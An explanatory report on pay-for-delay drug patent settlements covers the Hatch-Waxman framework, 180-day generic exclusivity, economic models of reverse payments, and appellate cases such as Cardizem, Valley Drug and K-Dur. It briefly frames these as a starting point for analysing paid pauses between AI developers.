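# Pay-for-delay drug patent settlements and paid pauses between AI developers

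## How generic drugs reach the market, and the antitrust rules that apply

A pay-for-delay settlement ends a patent lawsuit between a brand, the company that sells the original patented drug, and a generic, a company that wants to sell a copy. The brand sues the generic for infringing its patent. In the settlement, the generic agrees to stay off the market until a set date, and the brand gives it money or something worth money. Lawyers call that transfer a reverse payment because it goes from the company that sued to the company it sued. It is pay-for-delay if it buys a later entry date than the two companies would otherwise have agreed to or expected.

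The best-known example concerns AndroGel, a testosterone gel that Solvay Pharmaceuticals sold. In 2003 two generic makers, Actavis (then Watson Pharmaceuticals) and Paddock Laboratories, applied to sell copies. As the Supreme Court recounted in *F.T.C. v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), Solvay sued both, and the parties settled in 2006. Actavis promised to keep its copy off the market until August 31, 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, unless someone else brought out a generic sooner. It also promised to promote AndroGel to urologists. Solvay agreed to make payments, and Actavis's share was roughly $20 to $30 million a year, according to Noonan's summary of the ruling on the Patent Docs blog.

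Solvay, the patent owner, paid Actavis, the accused copier, even though Actavis had no claim for money against it. When a patent suit settles, one expects the accused copier to pay the patent owner, or at best to pay nothing. A generic company that has not started selling its drug has caused the brand-name company no losses, so it owes no damages. The brand-name company is willing to pay because a longer monopoly can be worth more to it than the payment, and the way the United States approves generic drugs gives it the chance to make such a deal.

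### The Hatch-Waxman Act, step by step

Congress set up the current system in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act. A new prescription drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which for an original drug requires long and costly testing. A generic maker can instead file a much shorter Abbreviated New Drug Application, showing that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the original, and that the two are bioequivalent (roughly, that the body absorbs them alike). It doesn't have to repeat the trials because it relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective, as the agency set out in its draft guidance *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017).

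The brand-name company must tell the FDA which patents cover its drug and when they expire, and the FDA publishes the list in a register called the Orange Book. The generic company must address patents in its application. It can state that the brand-name company has filed no patent information, that a patent has expired, that it will wait for a patent to expire, or that a patent is invalid or would not be infringed by its product. This last statement is called a paragraph IV challenge, after its place in the statute, and it usually leads to a lawsuit.

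Under the U.S. Code (2020), once the FDA confirms it has accepted the application for filing, the generic company has 20 days to notify the brand company and the patent owner and explain in detail why it thinks the patent is invalid or not infringed. They then have 45 days to sue. They can sue before any generic has been sold because Congress made filing the application an act of infringement. If they don't sue within 45 days, the FDA can approve the generic immediately. If they do, the FDA must generally withhold approval for 30 months from the date of the notice. This stay ends early if the trial court finds the patent invalid or not infringed, and a judge can shorten or lengthen it if either side unreasonably delays the case.

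A brand-name company that sues on time gets a 30-month delay in FDA approval of the generic without having to persuade a judge that it will probably win, as it would for an ordinary injunction before trial. If the 30 months run out with the case still pending, the FDA may approve the generic. Its maker can then launch, but risks paying damages if it later loses. Actavis was in roughly this position when the parties settled in 2006. The FDA had approved its gel, but the court had not yet ruled on the patent.

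The stay covers only patents that the brand listed before the generic applied. It is unclear how this limit applies to some unusual sequences of events, and Karst (2026), in *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals*, reports that the FDA has asked Congress to clarify this. The agency also wants generic makers with American factories to be able to file some challenges a month before anyone else, but neither change is law.

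### The 180-day prize for going first

Patent litigation is expensive, and a generic maker that defeats a patent clears the way for its competitors as well as itself. Congress therefore created a reward for the first filer, the first generic maker to submit a substantially complete application with a paragraph IV challenge. The first filer can earn 180 days during which the FDA will not give final approval to later challengers. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., tied this reward to the litigation risk the first filer takes on.

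The six months of exclusivity can be worth several hundred million dollars for a single drug, according to an estimate the Supreme Court quoted in Actavis. The Court also quoted a 2006 statement from the generic makers' trade association that the "vast majority" of a generic's potential profits come in that period.

Several details of the first filer's 180-day exclusivity matter for the deals. Companies that file on the same first day share the exclusivity. If every first filer loses it, no later applicant receives it. It blocks only other companies that use the abbreviated route. The brand already has full approval, so it can sell an authorized generic, an unbranded version of its own drug, and take part of the first filer's market during the 180 days.

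The FDA cannot approve later filers' generics until the first filer's 180 days of exclusivity have run. Under current law, that period begins only when the first filer starts selling, so a brand-name company that persuades the first filer to wait may also delay all the others.

### What Congress changed in 2003

Under the original Act, either the first filer's first sale or a court decision against the patent could start the 180 days. A first filer that settled its case and did not start selling triggered neither. The FDA warned in *Small Business Assistance* (2016), an explainer that still describes the older rules, that the start of the period could then be delayed indefinitely, and that a first filer could often delay all generic competition for a drug.

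The Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act of 2003 made the first filer's exclusivity forfeitable. The FDA counts six grounds for forfeiture. A first filer can lose its exclusivity by failing to market the drug, withdrawing its application, amending its patent challenge, failing to obtain tentative approval in time, or entering an agreement with the brand-name company, the patent owner or another applicant. It also loses exclusivity when all the patents expire. The ground covering agreements does not stop pay-for-delay on its own, because it applies only after a final ruling that the agreement broke antitrust law.

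The failure-to-market ground is also weaker than it sounds. The first filer forfeits its exclusivity on the later of two dates. One is at most 30 months after it applied. The other is 75 days after the patents behind its challenge have been found invalid or not infringed, in a final court decision or a court-approved settlement, or the brand has withdrawn their listing. An ordinary settlement contains no such finding, so if the first filer settles and no later challenger defeats every one of those patents, the second date never arrives.

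In a dispute over the antibiotic rifaximin, described in *A Costly 180* (Dickos, Koblitz and Karst, 2026), Actavis was again a first filer. It challenged all the listed patents and then took a license from the brand. A later applicant, Norwich, won in court on every patent except one, which covered the drug's use against a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Norwich had left that use off its label, so it had no reason to fight over the patent. In August 2026 the appeals court held that Actavis had not forfeited its exclusivity under the failure-to-market rule, because that one patent still stood. But the court tightened another ground for forfeiture. A first filer that misses the deadline for tentative approval can blame a change in the FDA's requirements, but it must now show that it would have met the deadline without that change. Dickos and colleagues expect more first filers to lose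 their exclusivity as a result.

In 2019 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported on a bill that would have gone further, to curb the "parking" of exclusivity. The bill would have let the FDA approve a later generic that was otherwise ready if certain conditions were met, including a 30-month wait.

The 2003 law also requires companies that settle a paragraph IV dispute to report the terms to the antitrust authorities. Without these reports, a regulator would have little chance of learning why a generic had not reached the market. Justia's summary of *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) lists the reporting duty among the signs that Congress wanted competition in this market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the AndroGel settlement under the 2003 law.

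### An uncertain right to exclude

Patents are an exception to the general rule against monopolies, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a case about a cancer drug. The law allows high prices for a time so that companies will pay for research. But the exception covers only what a valid patent claims. If a court decides that the patent office should never have granted the patent, or that the generic falls outside it, the generic can enter the market years before the patent's expiry date.

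The FDA does not check whether a patent listed in the Orange Book covers the drug. It has said that it lacks the expertise and resources to do so, and it leaves disputes to the companies and the courts.

When a brand-name drug maker and a generic maker settle a patent suit, neither knows whether the brand had a right to keep the generic out. The settlement may be an ordinary compromise over a doubtful claim, or it may remove the chance that a court would have opened the market. An outsider can't tell which from the agreed entry date alone, and antitrust law has to deal with both.

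### Three ways to judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban most business partnerships, but the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable in one of three ways, which differ mainly in how much the plaintiff has to prove.

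Under the per se rule, the harshest, courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects, because such agreements are so reliably harmful. The FTC's guide to the antitrust laws gives price fixing, market division and bid rigging as the standard cases. Companies cannot defend these agreements by arguing that their prices were fair or their motives good. In Palmer v. BRG of Georgia (1990), a seller of bar-exam courses had agreed to stay out of Georgia in return for a share of its competitor's revenue there. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. A reverse payment would look much like this agreement if there were no patent or lawsuit.

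Courts reserve a "quick look" for agreements outside the per se categories whose harm to customers would be obvious to an observer with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics." The plaintiff can then skip the detailed proof of market power and effects, and the defendants must justify the agreement immediately. The usual example is NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the college sports association had capped the number of football games its members could sell to television. The cap restricted output on its face. The Court still considered the association's justifications, because college leagues need some common rules to exist, but rejected them.

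Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) describes as a fact-specific inquiry into market power and effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market. If it does, the burden shifts to the defendants to show a benefit to competition, such as a better product or lower costs. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If the court is still undecided, it weighs the harm against the benefit.

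Many plaintiffs never get past the first step. In Ohio v. American Express (2018), the card company's contracts stopped shops from steering customers toward cheaper cards. The government proved that the fees shops paid had risen, but it lost because the Court required proof of harm to shops and cardholders taken together. The choice of test can therefore nearly decide a case. For reverse payments, the Supreme Court chose the rule of reason in Actavis.

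### Who can sue

The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all enforce antitrust law. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly and can bring criminal charges, with fines of up to $100 million for a company (more where the gains or losses were larger) and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, it prosecutes only clear and deliberate violations, such as price fixing. The FTC, which brought the AndroGel case, enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition," including everything the Sherman Act forbids. State attorneys general can sue under federal law or their own. Law360, in *Glenmark Reaches $29M Deal In Generics Price-Fixing Case*, reported a $29.6 million settlement in July 2026 between one generic maker and 48 states and territories.

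Buyers can also sue, because anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can seek treble damages, or three times the proven loss. A wholesaler that overpaid by $10 million because a generic came late could recover $30 million, plus attorneys' fees. FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* describes treble damages as often a far bigger deterrent than criminal punishment. That seems right for drug settlements, where the overcharge can continue for years. Hospitals and insurers are among those suing in the Revlimid case, and in September 2026 the New Jersey court refused to dismiss the claims it considered. But Law360's *3rd Circ. Upholds Dismissal Of Lipitor Pay-To-Delay Case* reports that a suit over a cholesterol drug failed in August 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

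Drug settlement cases contain American courts' most careful analysis of one company paying a rival to delay selling a competing product, so they are the obvious starting point for predicting how the law might treat an AI developer that pays another to pause. The developers would have no patent suit to settle, so they could not use the drug companies' main defense, but they might have a safety reason that the drug companies never had.

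## Why paying a challenger to wait is profitable, and what the payment reveals

A drug earns more in total with one seller than with two, because a generic's arrival lowers the price and much of what the brand loses goes to buyers, not to the generic. The two companies are therefore better off together if the generic stays off the market and they share the extra profit, which a reverse payment lets them do. Shapiro (2001) called this sharing of monopoly profit the hallmark of an anticompetitive settlement in *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements*, a working paper published in a journal in 2003. Erik Hovenkamp writes in *Antitrust Law and Patent Settlement Design* that the companies prefer a shared monopoly even if they think the patent is very probably invalid or not infringed.

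### A worked example

Suppose a patent has ten years left and the brand has a 50% chance of winning in court. Those odds are at least fair to the brand. Elhauge and Krueger (2012), in *Solving the Patent Settlement Puzzle*, cite three counts in which patent holders lost between 48% and 73% of decided cases, though decided cases may not be typical. Suppose also that the brand earns $100 million a year while it is alone on the market. Once the generic is selling, the brand earns $40 million a year and the generic earns $20 million.

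Entry cuts the two companies' combined profit from 100 to 60 a year. Buyers gain the 40 that the companies lose, and somewhat more if the lower price leads more people to buy the drug.

Assume for now that the court rules immediately and litigation costs nothing. The brand earns 1,000 over the ten years if it wins and 400 if it loses, so going to court is worth 700 to it on average. The generic earns 200 if it wins and nothing if it loses, for an average of 100.

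Now suppose they settle on an entry date with no payment. The brand wants at least 700, which it gets from five years alone (500) and five years of competition (200). The generic wants at least 100, which takes five years of sales. Year 5 is therefore the only date both will accept. Buyers get five years of competition, the same as they would get on average from the lawsuit, which would give them ten years or none with equal odds.

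If the brand pays the generic to stay out for all ten years, the brand collects 1,000 before the payment, and any payment between 100 and 300 leaves both companies at least as well off as they would expect to be in court. With a payment of 200, the brand keeps 800 instead of an expected 700, and the generic gets 200 instead of an expected 100. That 200 is as much as the generic would have earned by winning the case and selling the drug for ten years. Buyers fund both gains because they lose the five years of competition they could have expected.

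A weaker patent makes the deal more attractive. If the brand has only a 10% chance of winning, going to court is worth 460 to the brand and 180 to the generic, or 640 together. Keeping the generic out for the full term now adds 360 to their joint profit, up from 200. The generic will demand more money, at least 180, but the brand can pay up to 540 without doing worse than in court.

Paying for delay is profitable only if monopoly profit is larger than the two companies' combined profit under competition. If the generic could earn 70 a year by entering and the brand would lose only 60, the brand would have to pay more than it saved. Elhauge and Krueger point out that a company defending a payment by arguing that this condition was not met would in effect be admitting that it did not need the payment to settle.

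### From the payment to the delay

Suppose the case costs each side 10 in legal fees. Going to court is then worth 690 to the brand and 90 to the generic. Without a payment, the brand will accept any entry date from about year 4.8 onward and the generic will accept any date up to year 5.5, so they can settle on a date in that range.

A year of delay is worth 60 to the brand and costs the generic only 20. To save 10 in legal fees, the brand would therefore accept entry up to two months before year 5, and the generic would accept entry up to six months after it. If they split the difference, they will settle on about year 5.2. Elhauge and Krueger conclude that settlements with no payment usually delay entry a little, although the FTC and the Justice Department had assumed otherwise. The harm is much smaller than when the brand pays the generic.

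With a payment, the dates move as follows.

| Payment to the generic | Earliest entry the brand accepts | Latest entry the generic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 4.8 | year 5.5 |
| 10 | year 5 | year 6 |
| 40 | year 5.5 | year 7.5 |
| 70 | year 6 | year 9 |
| 130 | year 7 | year 10 |
| 310 | year 10 | year 10 |

The middle column is the important one. A brand that pays exactly 10 has spent what it saved on lawyers, and it will not accept entry before year 5. If it pays more than 10, it needs a date later than year 5, because otherwise it would do better in court. In general, the earliest date the brand will accept is

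P × T + (X − C) / (M − D)

where P is the brand's own estimate of its chance of winning, T is the remaining life of the patent, X is the payment, C is the brand's saved legal costs, and M and D are its yearly profits without and with the generic. The first term, P × T, is the entry date the brand expects from litigation. The second is the delay it must be getting for its money. For a payment of 130, that is (130 − 10) / 60, or two years.

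Two years is a minimum. The generic company would wait until year 10 for the same 130, and the actual date depends on who bargains better.

An outsider usually cannot learn P, because the brand will not disclose its lawyers' real opinion and a second court would have to retry the patent case to form its own. But the sign of the second term does not depend on P. If the payment X is larger than the legal bill C, the brand has agreed to a date later than the one it expected from litigation, whatever that date was. An outsider can therefore infer delay from the payment and the likely legal bill, without studying the patent.

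Shapiro wrote briefly in 2001 that, under the model's simple assumptions, a cash payment above saved litigation costs is "a clear signal that the settlement is likely to be anti ..." *Activating Actavis* (Edlin, Hemphill, Shapiro and colleagues, 2013) turned this reasoning into a procedure for trial courts after the Supreme Court relied on a similar argument in *Actavis*. The group later named it the Actavis inference. The relevant payment is what remains after subtracting the value of anything the generic company supplies in return, such as Actavis's promise to promote AndroGel to urologists.

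Some payments are so large that saved legal fees explain very little of them. Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues (2015) report in *The Actavis Inference* that the alleged payments in the AndroGel case exceeded $170 million to Actavis and came to $72 million for Paddock and its partner, Par Pharmaceuticals. The dissenting justices in *Actavis* quoted estimates of litigation costs ranging from $1.5 million per side to $10 million for a whole suit.

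Elhauge and Krueger reached the same threshold with a model in which litigation takes time. They test whether an agreed entry date is later than buyers could have expected from the lawsuit, and whether it gives the brand more protection than the strength of its patent justifies. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the case in the example takes two years. The generic maker could start selling before the ruling, but if it lost, it would owe the brand's lost profits of 60 a year after earning only 20. It will take that risk only if it thinks the brand's chance of winning is below one third. At 50% it waits, as Shapiro notes generic makers typically do. Entry then comes in year 2 if the generic maker wins and year 10 if it loses, which averages year 6, while a patent with a 50% chance of being upheld justifies only five years of protection. A brand that pays more than its legal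 costs will insist on a date after year 6, so the settlement fails both tests.

They also specify that only the brand's own legal costs (10 in the example) count, because the brand compares the settlement with what it would spend and earn by going to court. Earlier supporters of the test had used both sides' costs, which would be 20.

A brand that pays a challenger well above its own legal costs must also believe it has market power, because a company that already faces strong competition has no monopoly profit to share.

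The payment is less reliable as a sign that the patent is weak. In the example, losing the case would cost the brand 600, so it will never pay more than 600 times its chance of losing, plus 10. A payment of 310 therefore means that the brand put its chance of winning at 50% at most, and a payment of 130 means 80% at most. But if the drug were so profitable that entry would cost the brand 1,000 a year, a 3% chance of losing would justify a payment of 300. Edlin and colleagues accept this, but answer that a brand that pays to remove even a small risk of competition is still paying for delay.

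The inference also misses some harmful deals. The table shows that a payment of 10 is consistent with any entry date from year 5 to year 6. If the companies choose the midpoint, entry comes half a year late, even though the payment does not exceed the brand's saved costs. Edlin and colleagues say the test in effect assumes the brand has no bargaining power, an assumption that favors defendants.

### Objections from risk, optimism and unequal information

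Many of the economists and lawyers in this debate have a professional stake in it. Shapiro and Hemphill have consulted on reverse-payment cases, Elhauge has been an expert witness for plaintiffs and for defendants, and the main critics have ties to economic consulting firms. Even so, the disagreement is fairly narrow. Harris, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in an article also called *Activating Actavis*, accept that delay raises the companies' joint profit and that some payments buy delay, but they deny that a payment above legal costs is enough to show that it did.

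Their chief argument is that brands dislike risk. In their example, a patent has 100 months left and the brand has a 70% chance of winning, so litigation would bring entry after 70 months on average. A brand that earns much of its profit from this one drug may accept entry at 60 months to avoid the risk of losing. It might then pay the generic more than its legal costs and still let it in before month 70, leaving buyers better off than if the case had gone to court.

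The arithmetic is right. In the ten-year example, suppose the brand would pay 60 to avoid the uncertainty. It then behaves as if its legal costs were 70 instead of 10. The brand could pay the generic 40, four times its actual legal costs, and accept generic entry at year 4.5.

The same brand could settle without paying. It would accept entry as early as year 3.8 with no payment, and the generic would accept any date up to year 5.5. If they split that range, entry comes at about year 4.7. With a payment of 40, the range runs from year 4.5 to year 7.5, with a midpoint of year 6. The brand's fear of losing makes an early settlement possible, and the payment then delays entry.

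*Actavis and Error Costs* (Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues, 2014) makes this reply in more general terms. The reply relies on comparing the settlement with both the expected result of litigation and the settlement the companies would have reached without a large payment. A deal that is worse for buyers than either of these counts as anticompetitive. In 2001 Shapiro was wary of the second comparison. He proposed only that a settlement should leave consumers no worse off than litigation, and warned that always asking whether some better agreement was available would, if taken to an extreme, fail to respect patent rights. The later papers use a milder version of the comparison, limited to the deal these two companies would probably have made. Someone who rejects even this version will find the risk-aversion argument more persuasive. But Harris and colleagues seem to accept it, since they count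 a payment as beneficial only if the case would not have settled without it.

Edlin and colleagues have another reply, which is probably stronger. Even if the law allowed payments that come with early entry, the companies would agree to more delay. From any such deal, they can add a year of delay and raise the payment by 40. The brand gains 60 and pays 40, the generic loses 20 and receives 40, and both are 20 better off. They can repeat this until the patent expires, a path that Edlin and colleagues graph and call the "Ray of Delay". Only the fear of antitrust liability deters the companies, and they would have little to fear if a court had to reconstruct the brand's odds of winning before it could find a violation.

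Shapiro thought it reasonable to treat large public companies as risk-neutral, though perhaps not their managers. *Resolving Reverse-Payment Settlements with the Smoking Gun of Stock Price Movements* proposes using share prices as evidence in individual cases. If the brand's shares jump when it settles and nothing else explains the jump, investors have learned that generic competition will come later than they expected. Relief from risk cannot account for the rise, according to the article. The test should work best for companies that get a large part of their value from one drug, which are also the companies for which the risk-aversion defense is most plausible.

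Another objection is that the two companies may disagree about who would win the patent case. Suppose the brand thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the generic thinks the odds are even. In the ten-year example, the brand will refuse any entry date before year 6.8 and the generic will refuse to wait past year 5.5, so they cannot settle without a payment. The smallest payment that works is 40, with generic entry at year 7.5.

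The companies needed the payment to settle, but by either company's estimate it hurt buyers. They agreed on entry at year 7.5, while litigation would have brought entry on average at year 7 by the brand's estimate and year 5 by the generic's. Elhauge and Krueger prove that whenever companies need a payment above the brand's legal costs in order to settle, the agreed date is later than either expected from litigation. If the generic expects later entry than the brand does, they can settle without a payment. The payment is evidence of what the brand believed when it signed, and the brand may have been wrong about its own patent. If its true chance of winning was 80%, buyers did better with entry at year 7.5 than they would have on average from litigation.

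Harris and colleagues combine the two problems to get a payment that is both necessary and good for buyers. In their second illustration, the brand again has a 70% chance of winning, but because it dislikes risk, it would accept a date as early as 60 months. The overconfident generic will not wait past 55 months, so the two cannot settle without a payment. With a payment, the earliest date they can agree on is 65 months, five months sooner than the average outcome of litigation.

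Edlin and colleagues concede that such a case could exist and that companies able to prove they were in it would have a good justification. But they call the assumptions "quite particular", since the brand must be risk-averse while the generic is unreasonably optimistic. Month 65 is also only the earliest possible date, and both companies would gain by moving the date toward month 100.

Their argument that most patent suits settle anyway is weaker. Harris and colleagues respond that the relevant suits are those that settled with a payment, which may well be the hardest to settle without one. Some of these would presumably go to trial under a strict rule. The companies would then pay legal fees, but buyers would get the litigated result, which in the ten-year example is better for them than entry at year 7.5.

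Shapiro allowed that a payment might help two companies settle when one of them knows more about the market. A brand may know, for instance, that sales will soon fall because it plans to move patients to a newer drug. This could explain why the companies needed a payment, but not why a brand would pay more than its legal costs without getting a later date, because the formula uses only the brand's own figures. Elhauge and Krueger say their proof holds even when the companies disagree about the drug's future profits.

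They allow one exception. A generic with few assets might start selling before the ruling and be unable to pay damages if it lost. The brand could then lose money from litigation even if it won, so it might pay a large sum to settle even if the settlement gave it no more protection than its patent warrants.

The court's lack of information is a harder problem. Chiou and Schmidtke (2010) modeled a dispute in which both companies learn whether the patent is valid but the court does not. They concluded that a more lenient rule on settlements is acceptable only if the patents settled under it are, on average, more likely to be valid. Allowing unlimited payments would probably make them less likely to be valid, because companies gain more from settling when the patent is weak. In the ten-year example, a brand and a generic gain 360 by settling for the full term if the patent has a 10% chance of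 being valid, but only 40 if it has a 90% chance.

### Do payments encourage more challenges?

Defenders of the deals also argue that if the law forbids payments, some bad patents will never be challenged. Developing a generic and challenging a patent costs money, and a company will do it only if it expects enough in return. In the example, a challenge is worth 100 if it ends in a judgment and up to 300 if it ends in a settlement. A generic company that would have to spend 150 to get started would challenge the patent only if it could hope for a payment.

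Payments probably do attract challengers, but a challenge helps buyers only if it brings competition forward. If the companies settle for the full ten years, buyers get what they would have had without a challenge, and the 150 is wasted. If the generic enters in year 8, buyers gain two years of competition, so the argument has some force where something else stops the companies from choosing year 10. If payments are simply legal, the companies would choose year 10, and the argument has no force.

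Brands may prefer a strict settlement policy, because a brand known to pay off challengers will attract more of them, including some that mainly want to be bought off. Chiou and Schmidtke studied a challenger that must spend money on entry before the dispute begins. They found that a stricter policy deters this costly entry, which is better for the patent holder and may be more efficient overall.

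The objections make the inference a strong presumption rather than a certainty, and its supporters disagree about how strong it is. Elhauge and Krueger would let defendants overcome it only by showing that the generic could not have paid damages or that the payment had some separate benefit to competition. Edlin and colleagues would also let defendants present other evidence against it. Addanki and Butler (2013), in another article titled *Activating Actavis*, found no economic support for presuming these settlements either legal or illegal, and welcomed the Court's choice of the rule of reason.

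### How paying one rival can hold back many

The example so far has included only one generic company, but a popular drug attracts several. In most industries, that would make paying for delay a poor strategy. If a manufacturer paid one challenger to stay away, the next company that thought the patent was weak could enter the market or demand its own payment. In the example, the brand can afford to pay 300 in total, so if each challenger wants at least 100, a fourth makes the plan unprofitable.

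The 180-day exclusivity changes this. If the first filer agrees to wait, the others usually have to wait too, and then six months more. The brand can therefore pay one company and get protection from all of them. Edlin and colleagues write that such a settlement "effectively immunizes even a very weak patent from challenge" for that whole period.

The brand also has more to protect here. Prices fall somewhat when one generic is on the market and collapse when there are many. Edlin and colleagues cite an FTC estimate that a year after the first generic arrives, generics have about 90% of sales and cost about 15% of the brand's earlier price.

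When other generics are waiting to enter behind the first filer, its cooperation is more valuable to the brand and also cheaper to buy. In the version of the example without legal costs, suppose that other generics enter six months after the first one wins in court. From then on the brand earns 10 a year and the first generic 5. Going to court is now worth about 558 to the brand, down from 700, and about 29 to the first generic, down from 100. If the first generic can keep everyone out until the patent expires, the two companies gain about 414 by settling, twice as much as before. The brand will pay up to about 442, and the generic will accept as little as 29.

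Edlin and colleagues prove more generally that the joint gain from blocking competition is larger with several generics than with one. They also show that a payment above the brand's legal costs shortens the time during which several generics compete. It is less certain that buyers are always worse off than under litigation. They constructed a case in which buyers are not, but it needs rather extreme assumptions, including a brand that has no bargaining power and keeps nearly the whole market after the first generic enters.

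Edlin and colleagues developed their model partly in response to Kobayashi, Wright, Ginsburg and Tsai, who had argued that the inference fails when there are several generics because relying on it would mean condemning some settlements that raise welfare. Edlin and colleagues reply that companies could make these deals but would not choose to. In the critics' own model, companies facing no legal limits agree to no early entry, and the brand pays from 1.5 to more than 18 times its legal costs.

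A later filer can still break the bottleneck. If it defeats every patent behind the first filer's challenge, the first filer must launch promptly or forfeit its exclusivity. But the later filer has little reason to try. It pays the full cost of the lawsuit, and if it wins, the first filer can still launch and take the 180 days of exclusivity, when a generic makes most of its profit. After that, every other generic maker with an approved product can enter too, because a court ruling that a patent is invalid prevents the brand from enforcing it against anyone.

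The settlement can further reduce the later filer's reward. Actavis's promise to wait until 2015 lapsed if anyone else brought out a generic sooner, so if a later challenger had opened the market, Actavis could have started selling at once too.

Later challengers who fight may also settle. Edlin and colleagues looked at seven drugs from recent lawsuits and found that for five of them, other generics were waiting behind the first filer. The brand that made the antidepressant Effexor XR sued sixteen later filers and settled with them, and the first of these agreed to enter 11 months after the first filer. Solvay also paid Par and Paddock, who were behind Actavis in the line for AndroGel, which suggests that it still needed to pay later challengers despite the bottleneck. Par and Paddock received less than half as much as Actavis, and their original entry date was six months after Actavis's.

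For the other two drugs, Lamictal and Loestrin, the first filer agreed to enter six months before the patent expired. Its 180 days of exclusivity would fill that time, so no one else could compete before the patent ran out.

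## FTC v. Actavis: the three proposed rules and the Court's answer

By 2012 the federal appeals courts had split three ways on whether a brand-name drug company may pay a generic company to delay selling its version. One court had held such an agreement illegal per se. Another presumed it illegal but let the companies justify it. Three others allowed it almost automatically, as long as it excluded no more competition than the patent could. Most of these courts bind only the trial courts in their own region, or circuit, so the same payment could be illegal in Michigan and lawful in Florida.

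### Cardizem and the per se rule

The per se ruling concerned Cardizem CD, a once-a-day heart drug that Hoechst Marion Roussel sold. The patent on its active ingredient had expired in 1992, and the company was relying on a newer patent on versions that dissolve slowly, releasing no more than 45% of the ingredient within 18 hours. The first filer, Andrx, changed its application to specify at least 55%, but Hoechst continued its suit. In June 1997 Andrx told the patent court that it would start selling its copy as soon as the FDA approved it. The FDA gave tentative approval that September, and the two companies made a deal nine days later.

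Hoechst agreed to pay Andrx $40 million a year from the date of final approval. In return, Andrx would stay off the market and keep its 180-day exclusivity, which delayed every later generic. The patent suit continued during the payments, and Hoechst promised to raise the total to $100 million a year if Andrx won. By June 1999, when the companies settled the suit and ended the arrangement, Hoechst had paid $89.83 million.

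The Sixth Circuit called this a division of the market between competitors in which Hoechst kept the whole United States (*In re Cardizem CD Antitrust Litigation*, 2003). The court therefore refused to consider whether the deal had benefits, or even whether it had actually reduced competition. Andrx said it would have stayed out of the market anyway for fear of patent damages. The court left that question for trial but said a jury might find the claim hard to believe given the $89 million.

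In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had let a competitor sue over the same deal. But Cardizem is an imperfect guide to most pay-for-delay cases, because Hoechst and Andrx could not claim that their agreement had ended a lawsuit.

### The scope-of-the-patent test

Three months after Cardizem, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, disagreed with it in *Valley Drug Company v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2003). The case concerned Hytrin, an Abbott drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostates. Abbott had agreed to pay one generic maker, Geneva, $4.5 million a month to stay off the market, and another, Zenith, up to $6 million a quarter. Judge Anderson wrote that the court would readily have condemned these payments if Abbott had owned no patent, but Abbott did own one, and a patent gives its owner a right to exclude competitors.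 He told the trial court to work out first how much exclusion the patent allowed, and to apply ordinary antitrust law only to promises that went further. Geneva's promise not to sell any generic version of Hytrin, even a version the patent didn't cover, might be an example.

By then another court had declared Abbott's patent invalid. Anderson held that courts judge an agreement as of the day the companies sign it, so the invalidity ruling did not decide the matter. If a later ruling on the patent could expose companies to treble damages, they would be afraid to settle. He also doubted that the size of a payment was strong evidence of a weak patent. In a dispute over the antibiotic Cipro, the brand had paid a challenger at least $398 million to stay off the market, and its patent then survived reexamination by the patent office and three court challenges.

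The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied the same approach in 2006 to tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. The generic company had already won a ruling that the brand's patent was invalid. While appealing, the brand paid the generic company $21 million and licensed it to sell an unbranded version, and the two companies had the ruling erased. The Second Circuit found no violation. It conceded that its rule would help brands with weak patents most, but thought the benefits of settlement outweighed this. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, took the same view of the Cipro payments in 2008.

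Under the scope-of-the-patent test, a plaintiff had to show that the settlement excluded more than the patent could, that the brand had obtained the patent by fraud, or that its lawsuit was a sham. Plaintiffs can occasionally prove a sham. In a later, separate case about AndroGel, the FTC convinced a trial court in 2018 that Besins and AbbVie, which by then owned the drug, had brought sham litigation. An appeals court upheld that finding in 2020 but threw out an award of nearly half a billion dollars because the statute the FTC had used did not allow it. In reverse-payment cases, though, the test nearly always protected the companies. The defendants in the K-Dur litigation conceded that, by 2012, no court applying the test had let such a case reach trial.

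### K-Dur and presumptive illegality

Schering-Plough sold K-Dur, a potassium supplement. Potassium chloride is too well known to patent, so Schering's patent covered only the coating on the crystals. It was due to expire in September 2006. Upsher-Smith, the first filer, told the patent court that Schering's claims were baseless. In June 1997, hours before the judge was to rule, the companies settled. Upsher would wait until September 2001 to sell its generic and would receive $60 million. The agreement described the money as payment for licenses to several Upsher products, chiefly a cholesterol drug that both companies later abandoned. Another challenger, ESI Lederle, agreed to wait until January 2004 and received $15 million.

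Two appeals courts judged this settlement and reached opposite results. The FTC's commissioners had unanimously found both deals illegal in 2003, and Schering appealed. The Eleventh Circuit set aside the FTC's order in *Schering-Plough Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (2005). It found that the $60 million had paid only for the licenses, and accepted the money for ESI as part of a reasonable settlement within the patent's scope. Patently-O (2005), a patent law blog, quoted the court's explanation that neither the per se rule nor the rule of reason fit, because patents by their nature "cripple competition."

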